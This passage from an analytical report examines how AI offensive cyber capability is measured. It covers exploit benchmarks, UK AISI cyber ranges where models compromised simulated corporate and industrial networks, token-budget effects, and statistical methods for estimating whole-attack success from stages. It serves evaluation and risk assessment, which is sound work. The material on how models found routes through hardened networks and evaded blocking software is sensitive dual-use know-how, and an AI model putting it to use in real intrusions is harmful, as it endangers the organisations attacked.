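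Grading a crash by how much control it gives an attacker still leaves out what the program does. Three of the flaws that Mythos Preview found show this. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, lets an outsider crash any machine that accepts ordinary network connections. The crash gives no control, but it is all an attacker needs to halt a service. A second, in the video software FFmpeg, lets an attacker change a few bytes of memory, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to build an exploit from it. The third is in software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer. It lets one customer write into the host's memory, which is enough to crash the host for everyone, but Mythos Preview tried and failed to build a full exploit from it. The OpenBSD flaw gives the least control of the three, yet it may be the most useful to an attacker without further work.

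### Small models and isolated code

Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a good deal of the same work. Fort works at AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He isolated the code relevant to two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and showed it to eight small or openly available models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

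The models received a single function and some background about it, and Fort acknowledges that this did not test whether they could find flaws in a whole codebase. They discussed how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none built an exploit. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, written by a penetration tester, adds that the OpenBSD prompt pointed the models towards the part of the code containing the error.

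In *Needles and haystacks*, the code-scanning company Semgrep tested models on the same flaws with less help. Models given the whole file did not find the vulnerability. When the researchers narrowed the task to the right function, the models came closer, but none found the main flaw reliably. They succeeded once the prompt described how the flaw worked. Semgrep sells a competing kind of product, so both sides of this dispute have a stake in the result.

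Fort's own follow-up undermines the first result more than Semgrep's does. After a reader noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's fixed code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the fixed version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A model that calls all code vulnerable would have scored perfectly on the original test. The fixed function closely resembles the flawed one, which makes it a harder case than most safe code, so the false alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use. But an attacker or defender scanning thousands of functions would need it to be much lower.

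The two positions are compatible if searching for a flaw and recognising it are treated as separate stages. Small models can often recognise a simple flaw when something else, such as another program, has done the searching. The penetration tester notes that AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models inside its own scanning system, though it did not report doing the same for OpenBSD. A score for "finding the flaw" means little unless the evaluator says how much code the model had to search and how it behaved on code without flaws.

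The small-model results are hardly relevant to exploit building, where Fort concedes that Mythos Preview may stand apart. Epoch AI reaches a similarly split conclusion from a wider set of evidence. It finds a large improvement in exploit development, but cannot tell how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws for the same money, because the companies with access also spent far more on searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos Preview.

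### The months between partial and complete exploits

Partial results can serve as a warning if they usually come well before complete ones. There are only a few cases so far, and in all of them complete results followed soon after partial ones.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It could easily cause crashes and build some primitives inside V8's boundary, but it almost never finished an exploit. About two months later, on April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times on the Firefox flaws, where Opus 4.6 had near-zero success. In March, Anthropic was still describing Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This was accurate, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been wrongly reassured about later models.

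Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the earlier models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected a model this capable around November. ExploitBench could not have helped with this forecast, because Lee and Brumley published it five weeks after the announcement.

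ExploitBench did give some advance warning for public models. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed one exploit, and only in Codex. In July, it scored 40.7%, the highest of the public models that CAISI tested. On September 1, three and a half months after Lee and Brumley's paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, which requires code execution on all 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months. OpenAI's result came sooner, although the company planned to restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

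The intervals are measured between publications, and developers have their models for some time before they publish. They also come from companies that were working hard to improve general ability. Kimi K3 scored 32% with no complete exploits, and what will follow that partial result is not yet known. Still, the cases suggest that many middle-tier results deserve attention within weeks, and that waiting for the first complete exploit leaves little time. The exploits GPT-5.4 built in ExploitGym with defences off look like a better early sign than any count of crashes. It built 54 of them, and three still worked with the defences on, compared with 21 for its successor.

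The perfect score calls for some caution because the answers may have been in the training data. All 41 flaws are public, people have written about how to exploit some of them, and Lee and Brumley released their code and the transcripts of every public model's runs. Their random checks stop a model from reusing a memorised address, but not from remembering an approach. Carlini and colleagues, for example, saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws.

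OpenAI had the same concern and built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra achieved code execution on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens. While working on them, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit chain, which it cannot have memorised. In separate tests with human experts, on which OpenAI partly based its Critical rating, Astra went beyond the last step ExploitBench grades by building a chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page.

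## Simulated networks that count steps through a whole attack

An attacker who controls one computer usually still has to reach the machine that holds the data. Researchers test this later part of the attack chain on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. UK AISI has built several, and its 2026 results give some idea of how well a count of completed steps predicts full attacks.

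### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the range on which Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to take over all of it, with nobody defending it. The institute's experts planted weaknesses along a route of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a way through always exists.

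The score is the number of steps a model completes, averaged over several runs, usually ten. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the test software shows a model whether it has finished the whole task but gives no signal of partial progress. A model therefore has little opportunity to aim for partial credit, which ExploitBench's coaching messages encouraged.

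Before April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at 16 steps, but it never finished the attack. AISI then reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 was the second. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, published by Digital Watch, reports that it finished two of ten runs, and The Decoder, a technology news site, puts its average at around 22 steps.

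| Model | Average steps, all runs | Complete runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 | about 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |

The last column follows from the other two if a complete run counts as 32 steps. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported more complete runs, with six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5.

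### What an average of 16 steps foretold

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps out of 32 was, in hindsight, a sign that complete attacks were close, since Mythos Preview finished the range about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. But the unfinished runs suggest that 16 steps shouldn't be read as half an attack. On average, the newer models' unfinished runs stopped only two to four steps later than Opus 4.6's. Most of the improvement came from a few complete runs. If Mythos Preview's three complete runs had stopped where its other seven did, its average would have been about 18 steps instead of 22.

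One possible explanation is that the middle of the route has a hard stretch, and a model that gets past it can usually finish. An average of 16 would then mean that a model had reached the main obstacle and that the remaining steps were much easier. The averages can't confirm this, because Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs could have stopped at very different points. Counting the runs that ended at each step would settle the question.

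Opus 4.6 may also have been more dangerous than its record of no complete runs suggests. Zero successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%, so the model might have finished occasionally if the institute had run it more often. The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten, which is consistent with a true rate between 7% and 65%. The newer version succeeded six times in ten, which is consistent with a rate between 26% and 88%, so the doubling could be luck. The institute treats it as a real improvement, and the newer version's success on a second range supports this.

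Rapid early progress and scores on separate skills were both poor guides to how far GLM-5.2 would get through an attack. The Chinese open-weight model, which stalled after step 11, had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in the comparison. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular cyber skill, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, but on the ranges it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The institute gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

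Mythos Preview also did better on separate tasks than on a whole attack. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and each of those takes a human expert eight to 12 hours. On The Last Ones, with 40 times as many tokens, even the newer version failed four runs in ten. The attack's greater length may explain part of the difference, but a model on a range also has to work out which task comes next and keep track of what it has already gained.

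### Cooling Tower and unequal steps

UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it.

AISI warned that Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower was not necessarily evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The newer version then became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, so it must have had enough skill for both the IT and industrial parts of the attack. The earlier version might also have had enough industrial skill, but its failed runs could not show this.

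The semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had the same weakness, because a system that failed an early stage could not show any skill at later ones. An attacker who has bought access to a plant's control network could use the model for only the industrial part of the attack, and a low score on Cooling Tower would then greatly understate the danger.

The two ranges also show that steps vary in difficulty. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones in six runs out of ten and the seven-step attack on Cooling Tower in three. That difference could be chance, but two models had completed the longer attack before any model completed the shorter one. Each step is worth 3% of the score on The Last Ones and 14% on Cooling Tower, regardless of its difficulty.

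Steps also differ in harm. The route through The Last Ones begins with reconnaissance, which gives the attacker knowledge of the network, and ends with control of the whole network, but two more steps raise the score by the same amount at either end. UK AISI's charts partly make up for this by marking named milestones, which show which parts of the attack a model has completed. But a milestone's position on the planned route doesn't measure how much damage an intruder could do from there. If a criminal wants data stored on a machine halfway along the route, 16 steps could be a complete attack.

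### How the token budget changes the count

A run can also end because the model has used up its tokens. On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as they used more of their 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with that budget and was still improving at the limit, and the institute expects that it would have gone further with more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues studied this effect on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss much of the progress between generations. They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. Both ends of the range matter for judging danger, because results at small budgets indicate what a poorly funded attacker could do and results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded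 one could do.

The narrow tasks provide the clearest case of a failure caused by the token budget. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but not the sixth. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model lacked some skill.

A fixed token limit constrains long tasks most. UK AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens that any AI agent needed to solve them. According to The Decoder's summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Using round figures of one million for an hour and one billion for a week, a 20-hour task like The Last Ones would need between about 60 million and 270 million tokens, depending on whether the week means 168 hours or 40 working hours.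 This very rough estimate puts it close to the limit of 100 million, so a run may finish only if it uses tokens efficiently.

A model's progress curve can help show whether it lacked tokens or skill. A model still completing steps when its budget ran out might well have continued with more tokens. A larger budget seems less likely to help if the model had made no progress for tens of millions of tokens, as when GLM-5.2 stalled. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat stretch can also come from the test's other limits, such as a cap on turns or poor handling of a long record. The later parts of some curves also rest on few runs. Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so a change in its average around that point could come from the change in sample.

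Attackers can often afford to exceed an evaluator's token limit. At the advertised prices UK AISI used, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a criminal could double that budget for less than $100 more. The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Low prices do not make up for every weakness, though. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best model at the time.

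Ten separate runs of 100 million tokens are also different from one run of a billion. Separate runs help when the outcome depends on luck, because one may take a better turn early on. They help less when every run stops at the same obstacle, since each has to start the network from the beginning. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts gave the smallest gains on tasks where a model works in a persistent environment, but their comparison did not include The Last Ones.

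### Zero Energy, a range without a planned route

By autumn 2026 UK AISI had a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network has separate areas for corporate work, management and research, and automated protection software runs on its machines. AISI gave the model only its objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research area.

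The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, and its typical run took about three times as long. Twelve successes in twelve runs is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even that would be far higher than any rate the institute had reported on The Last Ones in the spring.

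A time limit could easily have turned these successes into partial results. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have stopped at least six of its 11 successful runs before the end, and the model would have appeared to fail most of the time. A token limit would have been less of a problem for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit on The Last Ones.

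Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and that the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Thesis9 doesn't report the stage at which the runs ended, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have made no progress at all or stopped one move short of the research area. Without that information, nobody can use Zero Energy to check whether partial progress by one model predicted success by the next. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. On September 1, about two months later, it was reporting results for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the range in every completed run.

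Scores on separate tasks would not have given much warning either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on single-skill challenges. On those that simulate network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On those in vulnerability research and exploitation, the scores were 85% and 100%. Both sets of scores were too close to the maximum to reveal a difference that decided every run on Zero Energy.

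#### Counting steps when nobody planned them

Evaluators know the route through The Last Ones and can check off each step, but no such list existed for Zero Energy before the first model got through. The institute says that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. An experiment that rules out one way in is progress for an attacker, but a score based on access would not count it because the model gains no access.

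If evaluators score models by how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's route they complete, a model that finds another route would lose credit for skipping steps it did not need. *AutoPenBench*'s task-specific milestones have the same weakness. Evaluators can instead count what an attacker holds at the end of a run, such as machines or accounts. This count doesn't depend on the route, but it gives a worthless machine the same credit as a valuable one unless someone assigns them weights.

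#### The setup error and what the range left out

A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details but effectively started with a foothold inside the network, much as attackers do in The Last Ones. The result therefore provides little evidence about their ability to break in from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, so that the institute can measure entry and later movement separately.

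It is unclear how much easier the error made the attack. If entry was the hardest stage, the models skipped most of the difficulty and could score much lower on a test that starts from outside the network. The error matters much less if the hardest stage was getting from the corporate systems into the protected research area. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried the same range, which suggests that the attack was still hard despite the error.

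Zorz lists other ways the network was easier to attack than a real one. No human or AI team responded to the attack. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The objective was narrow: a model succeeded once it obtained the administrator's credential for the research area, and it did not have to steal or damage anything. The fictional company had no cloud systems, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most organisations have. Some of these differences could have made the attack harder, since a smaller and tidier network offers fewer ways in.

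The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better set-up, a larger budget or a human directing the model could all improve performance. This fairly describes the models' skill on this network. The result would be a floor for real networks only if this network were at least as hard to attack, which is doubtful because nobody was defending it. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against what it calls fully hardened targets. The two organisations' findings don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different systems and may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

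### Paths through an attack tree

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* deals with alternative routes by planning several of them. The company says it studies real incidents, extracts the decisions that the attackers faced, and arranges them in an attack tree. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches below it are different ways to reach the goal. Each point has conditions attached. To read a protected file, for example, an attacker might take over an employee's account, which requires a way to obtain the account, or exploit the server that stores the file, which requires a flaw in the server.

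The benchmark measures three levels:

- Task level: one skill, such as writing a piece of code.
- Path level: a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree.
- Campaign level: a whole attack with several possible paths, obstacles and uncertainty.

A path score fits real attacks better than a position on a single route, because a model doesn't lose credit for taking another valid branch. Irregular also records whether a model failed by choosing the wrong branch, following a plan that leads nowhere, not fixing its own errors, or making an assumption about the network that cannot be true. These records could help explain stalls like GLM-5.2's. For example, a model that repeatedly loses track of which accounts it holds probably has trouble with sustaining a long operation rather than with any one step.

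The scenarios also include obstacles that The Last Ones lacks. Monitoring tools react to what the attacker does, and simulated employees with varying security awareness respond to attempts to deceive them. Irregular builds each network from scratch and keeps the scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But this also means outsiders cannot check whether the trees are realistic or whether two paths with the same score are equally hard. Irregular describes its measurement of how errors build up over a long run as coarse, and acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the defenders and other people in a real organisation.

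An attack tree also contains only the routes its authors thought of. On Zero Energy, the Astra models found routes through a network whose designers had planted none, and a tree written in advance might have missed them. Evaluators who check the final objective could still count a campaign-level success, but they would find it hard to give partial credit along an unforeseen route.

Despite the richer records, the public results from CyScenarioBench have mostly been counts of solved tasks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* has since presented a scoring method for whole scenarios.

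### Separate scores for entry and spread

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests two parts of the attack separately, which avoids the problem that Cooling Tower exposed. In the first test, a model attacks internet-facing web applications, as an intruder might to gain a foothold. In the second, it starts with an entry point and tries to spread through an internal network, so a model that is bad at breaking in can still show what it would do once inside.

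The team at Fudan University in China tested six AI systems with and without hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, had the best results.

| Part of the attack | Size of the test | Solved without hints | Solved with more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry through web applications | 110 flaws in 15 applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spread through internal networks | 156 machines in 8 networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

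Without hints, the model received only a web address or the address of the entry point. Hints for the web applications said which pages had flaws and, at the highest hint level, what type of flaw each had. Hints for the internal networks gave the layout and then specific known flaws. Hints roughly doubled the success rate for entry and raised the rate for spread by about half. Much of the difficulty of breaking in was therefore knowing where to look, and a human partner or a scanning tool could supply that information. Even with the most useful hints, GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the web tasks.

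The two percentages are shares of separate tasks, not the odds of completing each part of an attack. An attacker needs only one way into a company, and the applications have about seven flaws each on average. If a model's 16.1% success rate applied independently to every flaw, the model would exploit at least one flaw in about 72% of the applications. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the easier applications and some flaws give an attacker no foothold. Still, 16.1% may considerably understate how often the model could get in. Combining it with the figure for spread to estimate success across a whole attack raises further statistical problems.

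These scores also leave out valid flaws that models found during the tests but that were not on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. An attacker could use these flaws as readily as the listed ones, as with the unassigned flaws that models exploited in ExploitGym.

Liu and colleagues published their test in June 2026, before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current models. Separating the two parts is still useful. UK AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy, and the comparison would show how much of the Astra models' success depended on the extra access at the start.

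### Attacks that defenders could interrupt

On a defended network, a model that sets off an alarm at step 5 might never complete step 6. Step counts from The Last Ones are therefore closest to what would happen at an organisation where nobody monitors the network. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own once someone had given it network access.

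Some of AgentCyberRange's networks have defences that react, including honeypots (decoy machines that reveal intruders) and software that blocks suspicious programs. The models sometimes got past the blocking software by changing their attacks, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have noticed. Counting compromised machines would give a model the same credit whether or not it raised alarms, so evaluators need to record the alarms too.

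Testing models against human defenders would be more demanding. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful assessments now probably need people who can detect and counter an attack, because models have become too capable for simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that reaches step 20 against one team might reach only step 8 against a better one, which would make scores from different tests hard to compare.

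For now, the best evidence on this point comes from Irregular's set of separate challenges in evading detection, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeded on Zero Energy with almost no measured improvement in evading detection, the skill that an actively defended network would test.

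## Statistical estimates of whole-attack success from its stages

If a model fails all ten of its runs on a cyber range, its true success rate could be 10% or one in a million. More runs would narrow the range, but a rare success may take hundreds of runs to appear, and each run can last hours. Evaluators have therefore tried to estimate a model's chance of completing a whole attack from its results on each stage.

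In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced three ways to estimate a model's chance of completing a whole task. They begin by running the whole task several times. If the model never succeeds, they estimate its chance of passing each milestone. If it never passes a given milestone, a human expert helps it, and they count that help against the model. As a last resort, they calculate how likely the model is to produce one known solution.

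### The milestone method

The milestone method applies to tasks in which the model has to pass every milestone in a fixed order. Evaluators start the model at each milestone, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and record how often it succeeds. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate as

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

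where $P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$ is the chance of passing a milestone from a state in which the previous one is complete. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which also gives an upper limit when the model fails every run.

Suppose an attack has four stages, and a model's chances of passing them are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. Ten runs of the whole attack would have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one success, and evaluators would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Only 8% of the runs would reach the last stage, where the model is weakest.

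Testing the stages separately gives a more precise estimate. With 100 tests of each stage, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 100 runs of the whole attack. The whole runs involve fewer stage attempts because many end early, but even 175 whole runs, which would involve about as many stage attempts as the separate tests, would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

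The average of the four chances is 0.4, which is 50 times the chance of completing the attack. Models with the same average can also differ greatly in what they can complete.

| Chances of passing the four stages | Average | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.6% |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.425 | 1.6% |
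| 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.55 | 0.70 | 22% |

In the fourth row, the model has improved only at the last stage, which barely changes its average but doubles its chance of completing the attack. In the last row, it has improved at every stage, and its chance of completing the attack has risen 28-fold while its average has less than doubled. This is one reason complete attacks can appear suddenly even when a model's skills have improved steadily.

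### Expert best-of-N and the golden solution

In the expert best-of-N method, evaluators sample N possible actions from the model at each step and sort them from most to least likely. A human expert chooses the first action on the list that seems to make progress. If that action is in position $i$, the help counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of information, and the estimated chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

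over the $k$ steps of the task. If the expert takes the first action at two steps and the third action at another, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/48, or about 5.6 bits of help. The method works for tasks that have no obvious milestones, and it can bring out behaviour that the model would rarely show alone.

The golden-solution method requires no expert during the test. Evaluators take a human-written solution and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token. If the solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the result is about 1 in 38,000. This is the chance of producing that exact text, so it is a lower bound on the chance of success. The model might have thousands of other ways to solve the task, in which case the true success rate could be many orders of magnitude higher.

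### How the estimates compared with measured success

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete, so that the estimates could be compared with measured success rates. None of the tasks was a cyberattack. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running commands, writing Python and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, which should favour the milestone method, and ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times.

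They first graded the whole runs strictly, counting a success only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The milestone estimates then agreed well with the measured rates, and only one task fell outside its 97.5% interval. But an attacker only cares about the outcome. When the team graded just the final answer, the true success rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. These are five of the ten:

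| Task | Measured success, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales data | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of a refrigerant | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Modifying and rerunning a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

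The milestone estimates were too low mainly because models found other ways to reach the answer. One model worked in marathons per hour instead of the milestone's kilometres per hour. Another milestone had only 12 possible answers, so a model that had failed earlier milestones had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. Both the strict grading and the milestone estimates excluded such runs.

Expert best-of-N did worse on most tasks because it counts help that the model does not need. Even when almost any action would work and the expert takes the first one, the method halves the estimated chance of success. Eight such steps reduce the estimate to 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which is what the method gave for the doubling task, although the model almost always completed it. No conversion from bits to probabilities can fully correct this, because adding enough trivial steps to an easy task gives it the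 same bit count as a hard one. The team also tried counting how many of the sampled actions would make progress, which usually brought the estimates much closer to the measured rates.

The milestone estimates were usually at least about half the true rate, an error that many safety decisions could tolerate. On the hardest task, however, the estimate was 30 times too low. That was the only task with a success rate below 25%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well these methods estimate rare successes, which is what Phuong and colleagues designed them to do.

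### Assumptions that fail in real attacks

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer only if the attack has a single route. Suppose an attacker with the four-stage model can also try to log in with stolen passwords, which works 5% of the time. Trying both routes gives a 5.8% chance of success, seven times the milestone estimate. Evaluators could estimate each route separately, but they would have to know every route. On Zero Energy, the successful models found routes that nobody had planned.

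The estimate also depends on the starting state at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues prepared it from a human-written solution, while Højmark and colleagues usually used the model's own successful work. On the program-editing task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions that made the next milestone harder, which led to the estimate of 0.1%. When the team started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Under strict grading, one run in 100 succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, so this result can't show which estimate was better. In a network attack, a prepared state could leave out alarms the model would have set off or accounts it would have locked, which could make the estimate too high. ExploitBench's tier-to-tier rates avoid prepared states, since each model reaches a tier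 through its own work, but very few cases remain at the later tiers.

Failures at different stages can also share a cause. Suppose a model refuses to cooperate in nine runs out of ten and passes every stage in the tenth. Separate tests of four stages would each show a 10% success rate, and multiplying these rates would put the chance of completing the whole attack at 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 10. A misleading instruction or a badly configured tool could have the same effect, so evaluators should check why runs failed before multiplying stage success rates.

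### Many attempts and saved progress

A milestone estimate usually describes a single attempt, but real attackers try again. How quickly they succeed depends on how much progress they lose when a stage fails. With the four stages above, an attacker who can retry a failed stage without losing earlier progress needs about 18 stage attempts on average, while one who has to start over after every failure needs 285. Someone developing an exploit on their own computer can save each working part, but an intruder whom defenders expel may have to start again from outside the network.

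Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how much this matters when a model fails every test. If each of $k$ milestones has the same small chance $p$, the probability of finishing within a large number of attempts $B$ is approximately

$$Bp^k \quad \text{if every failure erases all progress}$$

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \quad \text{if the attacker keeps all progress}$$

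provided that the result is still small. $B$ counts attempts at single milestones rather than at the whole task.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to a result from Phuong and colleagues. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper", and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete trial. Forty failures on the whole task would have given a limit of about 9% at the same confidence level, so the reported limit is low mostly because it multiplies probabilities across the milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that someone could make 185 attempts before the chance of success might exceed 1% if every failure erases all progress, but only ten if the attacker keeps it.

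Ruling out danger from persistent attackers could therefore require an impractical number of tests. For a four-milestone task and an attacker who makes a million attempts, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 failed tests if each failure erases all progress, and 16 million if progress is kept. These figures depend on the prepared states being at least as favourable as those a model reaches itself, which the tests do not check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume away skipped milestones and alternative routes, the main problem Højmark and colleagues found.

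### Methods from rare-event statistics

Højmark and colleagues recommended using methods from the statistics of rare events, and researchers have since made progress on simpler problems. One such method is importance sampling, in which researchers make a rare event more common and then correct for the change. If an altered model produces a certain output once in 100 tries and the original would produce it once in a million, researchers count each occurrence as 1/10,000 of one. Expert best-of-N works similarly but applies the wrong correction.

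*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used importance sampling to estimate how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the input fixed and changed the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely in its output. The study covered more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events of one type with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for training.

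These results are still far from estimating the probability that a cyberattack succeeds. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of certain tokens. For the rarest events on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Their method also needs a way to measure whether the search is getting closer to the event, and it is unclear what that measure would be for an unknown route through a network.

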